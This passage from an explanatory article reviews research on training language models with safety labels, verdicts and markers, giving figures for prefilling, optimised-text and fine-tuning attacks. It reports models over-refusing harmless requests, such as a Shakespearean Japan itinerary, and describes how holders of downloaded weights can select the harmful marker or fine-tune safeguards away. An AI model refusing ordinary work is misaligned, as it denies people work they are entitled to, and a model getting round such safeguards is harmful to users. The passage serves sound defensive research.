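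The model therefore learns to check its own writing at regular intervals and to stop if it labels the text unsafe. Training it to stop matters because a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, as the fine-tuned coding models did.

In the medical world, verdicts reduced the attack success rate to 7.6% during use and 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Filtering the same statements without adding verdicts left rates of 30.6% and 43.2%. General accuracy was 75% with verdicts and 54% when the researchers removed every mention of an unsafe outcome.

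They also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers under the prefilling attack and under an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request.

| Where the model saw verdicts | Prefilling attack | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
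| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection came from post-training. Including verdicts in pretraining did not help by itself, but it more than halved the remaining failures when post-training also included them.

They also improved recognition. The model trained on verdicts only in post-training identified 80.4% of unsafe answers in a classification test, while the one trained on them in both stages identified 91.2%, though more of its alarms were false (5.1%, up from 2.2%). Both models were trained on the same web pages, so this is better evidence for labelling than a comparison with a filtered model. The advantage shrank as models got larger, up to the maximum tested size of 4 billion parameters, so it may be small in leading models.

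More frequent verdicts work better. In a smaller model, the prefilling attack succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 33% of the time with one every 1,000. Even with a verdict every 100 words, the model can write a slur or a short dangerous instruction before it stops.

### A separate channel for control

All these labels are in the same stream of text as the user's words, which can make the labels less effective. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Mancelle-3B, a model that receives its labels separately.

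The researchers cut the training documents into short segments and used another model's internal features to describe what each segment was about. They filtered and grouped those features into 844 labels, each marked as present or absent. One part of the network receives only the labels, and the part that writes text can use information from it but cannot change it. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the earlier text was less useful for predicting what came next, which forced the model to rely on the labels. When nobody is steering the model, it predicts the labels for its next segment.

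To test the channel, they steered models towards a chosen concept and had an attacker add text to the prompt to stop the models expressing it. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Two stronger open models steered by ordinary instructions kept 26% and 19%.

Those models had no special training for the task. A more comparable model, fine-tuned on similar steered conversations, kept 85%, so the separate channel added little against this attack. The channel helped more when the attacker could optimise the model's input numerically. Mancelle-3B then kept 81%, while the fine-tuned models kept between 33% and 42%. An attacker who could alter internal activations weakened Mancelle-3B's steering about as much as the other models'.

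Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to train without repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. They instead repeated their data nearly ten times, and they blame this repetition for their model scoring 35% on a general knowledge test, where the comparable model scored 38.6%. Their main tests measured whether a model kept expressing a concept, not whether it avoided abuse or refused harmful requests, so the method is promising for safety but has yet to be tested there.

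### When to start

Labels seem to work best when the model sees them well before the end of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues trained some models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and added markers only to the rest. Neither set of models did as well as those trained with markers from the start. Maini and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when the warning marker was used only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when it was in the pretraining data.

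Starting at the very beginning isn't always best, though. Sam and colleagues trained models on safe text alone and then introduced rewritten pages, refusals and warning markers after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. A fourth model never saw them in pretraining. The best starting point depended on how the model chose its words:

- With ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models. After fine-tuning on mathematics, 20% was best.
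- With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the safest models on plain harmful requests. Against optimised attack text, starting at 20% or 60% was much better.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language before it can make good use of safety material. They also suggest that SafeBeam needs a strong association between the warning marker and harmful text, which takes longer to build. They did not test either explanation. A later start also meant that the model saw less safety material in total. Safety did not always rise with the amount of material, so timing probably matters, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

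Developers may not need to label everything. Korbak and colleagues note that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 with labels on only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### When the labels are wrong

A toxicity label is a guess, so a developer who relies on it has the same problem as an auditor who guesses race from surnames.

The toxic sentences a classifier misses limit how much a marker can reduce toxicity. Suppose 5% of sentences are toxic and the classifier misses a fifth of them. Even if it makes no other mistakes, about 1% of the sentences it marks good will be toxic, so a model that imitates those sentences perfectly will be toxic about 1% of the time.

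False alarms are often more common, because most text is harmless. The classifier Li and colleagues used for their verdicts correctly identified 91.3% of unsafe chatbot answers and 96.4% of safe ones. If it were equally accurate on web pages and 1% of passages were unsafe, then out of 10,000 passages it would flag 91 unsafe ones and 356 safe ones, so about four in five of its unsafe verdicts would be wrong.

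Wrongly flagging harmless text does less damage when the text is labelled than when it is removed, because the model still trains on it. But the model also learns to avoid writing anything similar. If a classifier marks harmless sentences in African American English as bad, a model prompted with the good marker should understand the dialect better than a filtered model would, but it may be just as unlikely to use it. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias against marginalised groups could affect their method.

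### Refusing too much

A model trained on many refusals may start to refuse ordinary requests. Maini and colleagues tested their model with 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found no increase in refusals. But when Li and colleagues gave the same model everyday requests, it was helpful 88.7% of the time, compared with 93.7% for their own ordinary model. Maini's model refused to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, because this would not be "culturally appropriate", and refused to help advertise a nappy.

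The model trained on labelled data followed precise instructions about half as often as the ordinary model (13% against 27%). The two models had different pretraining and post-training, so the labelled data may not have caused the gap. The model with safety verdicts was helpful 96% of the time, which suggests that labelling doesn't have to cause over-refusal.

The way the model generates text also matters. Sam and colleagues found that when the model used SafeBeam, an earlier start led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests but better answers to the rest.

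### What the labels leave in the model

A model trained on labelled text can still do what the labels warn against. This matters most for dangerous facts, because a document that explains how to alter a virus teaches the method even with a warning attached.

The bad marker is also available to anyone who controls how the model runs. A user of a company's chatbot can't normally change the marker at the start of a reply, but someone who downloads the weights can choose the bad one, or undo the block that stops the model from producing it. Prabhumoye and colleagues say that their toxic label would make the model write toxic text. A lender that records race to correct its scores could likewise use the record to discriminate, so whether either method is safe depends on who can access the sensitive label.

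Safety verdicts give users no harmful setting to select, but fine-tuning can remove them. Li and colleagues first assumed that a company controlled the fine-tuning. The company mixed about 30 of its own safety examples into any data a customer supplied and made every reply begin with a verdict. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests. Without these two precautions, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded model, the rate was 79.5%. Even fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the rate from 0% to about 21%.
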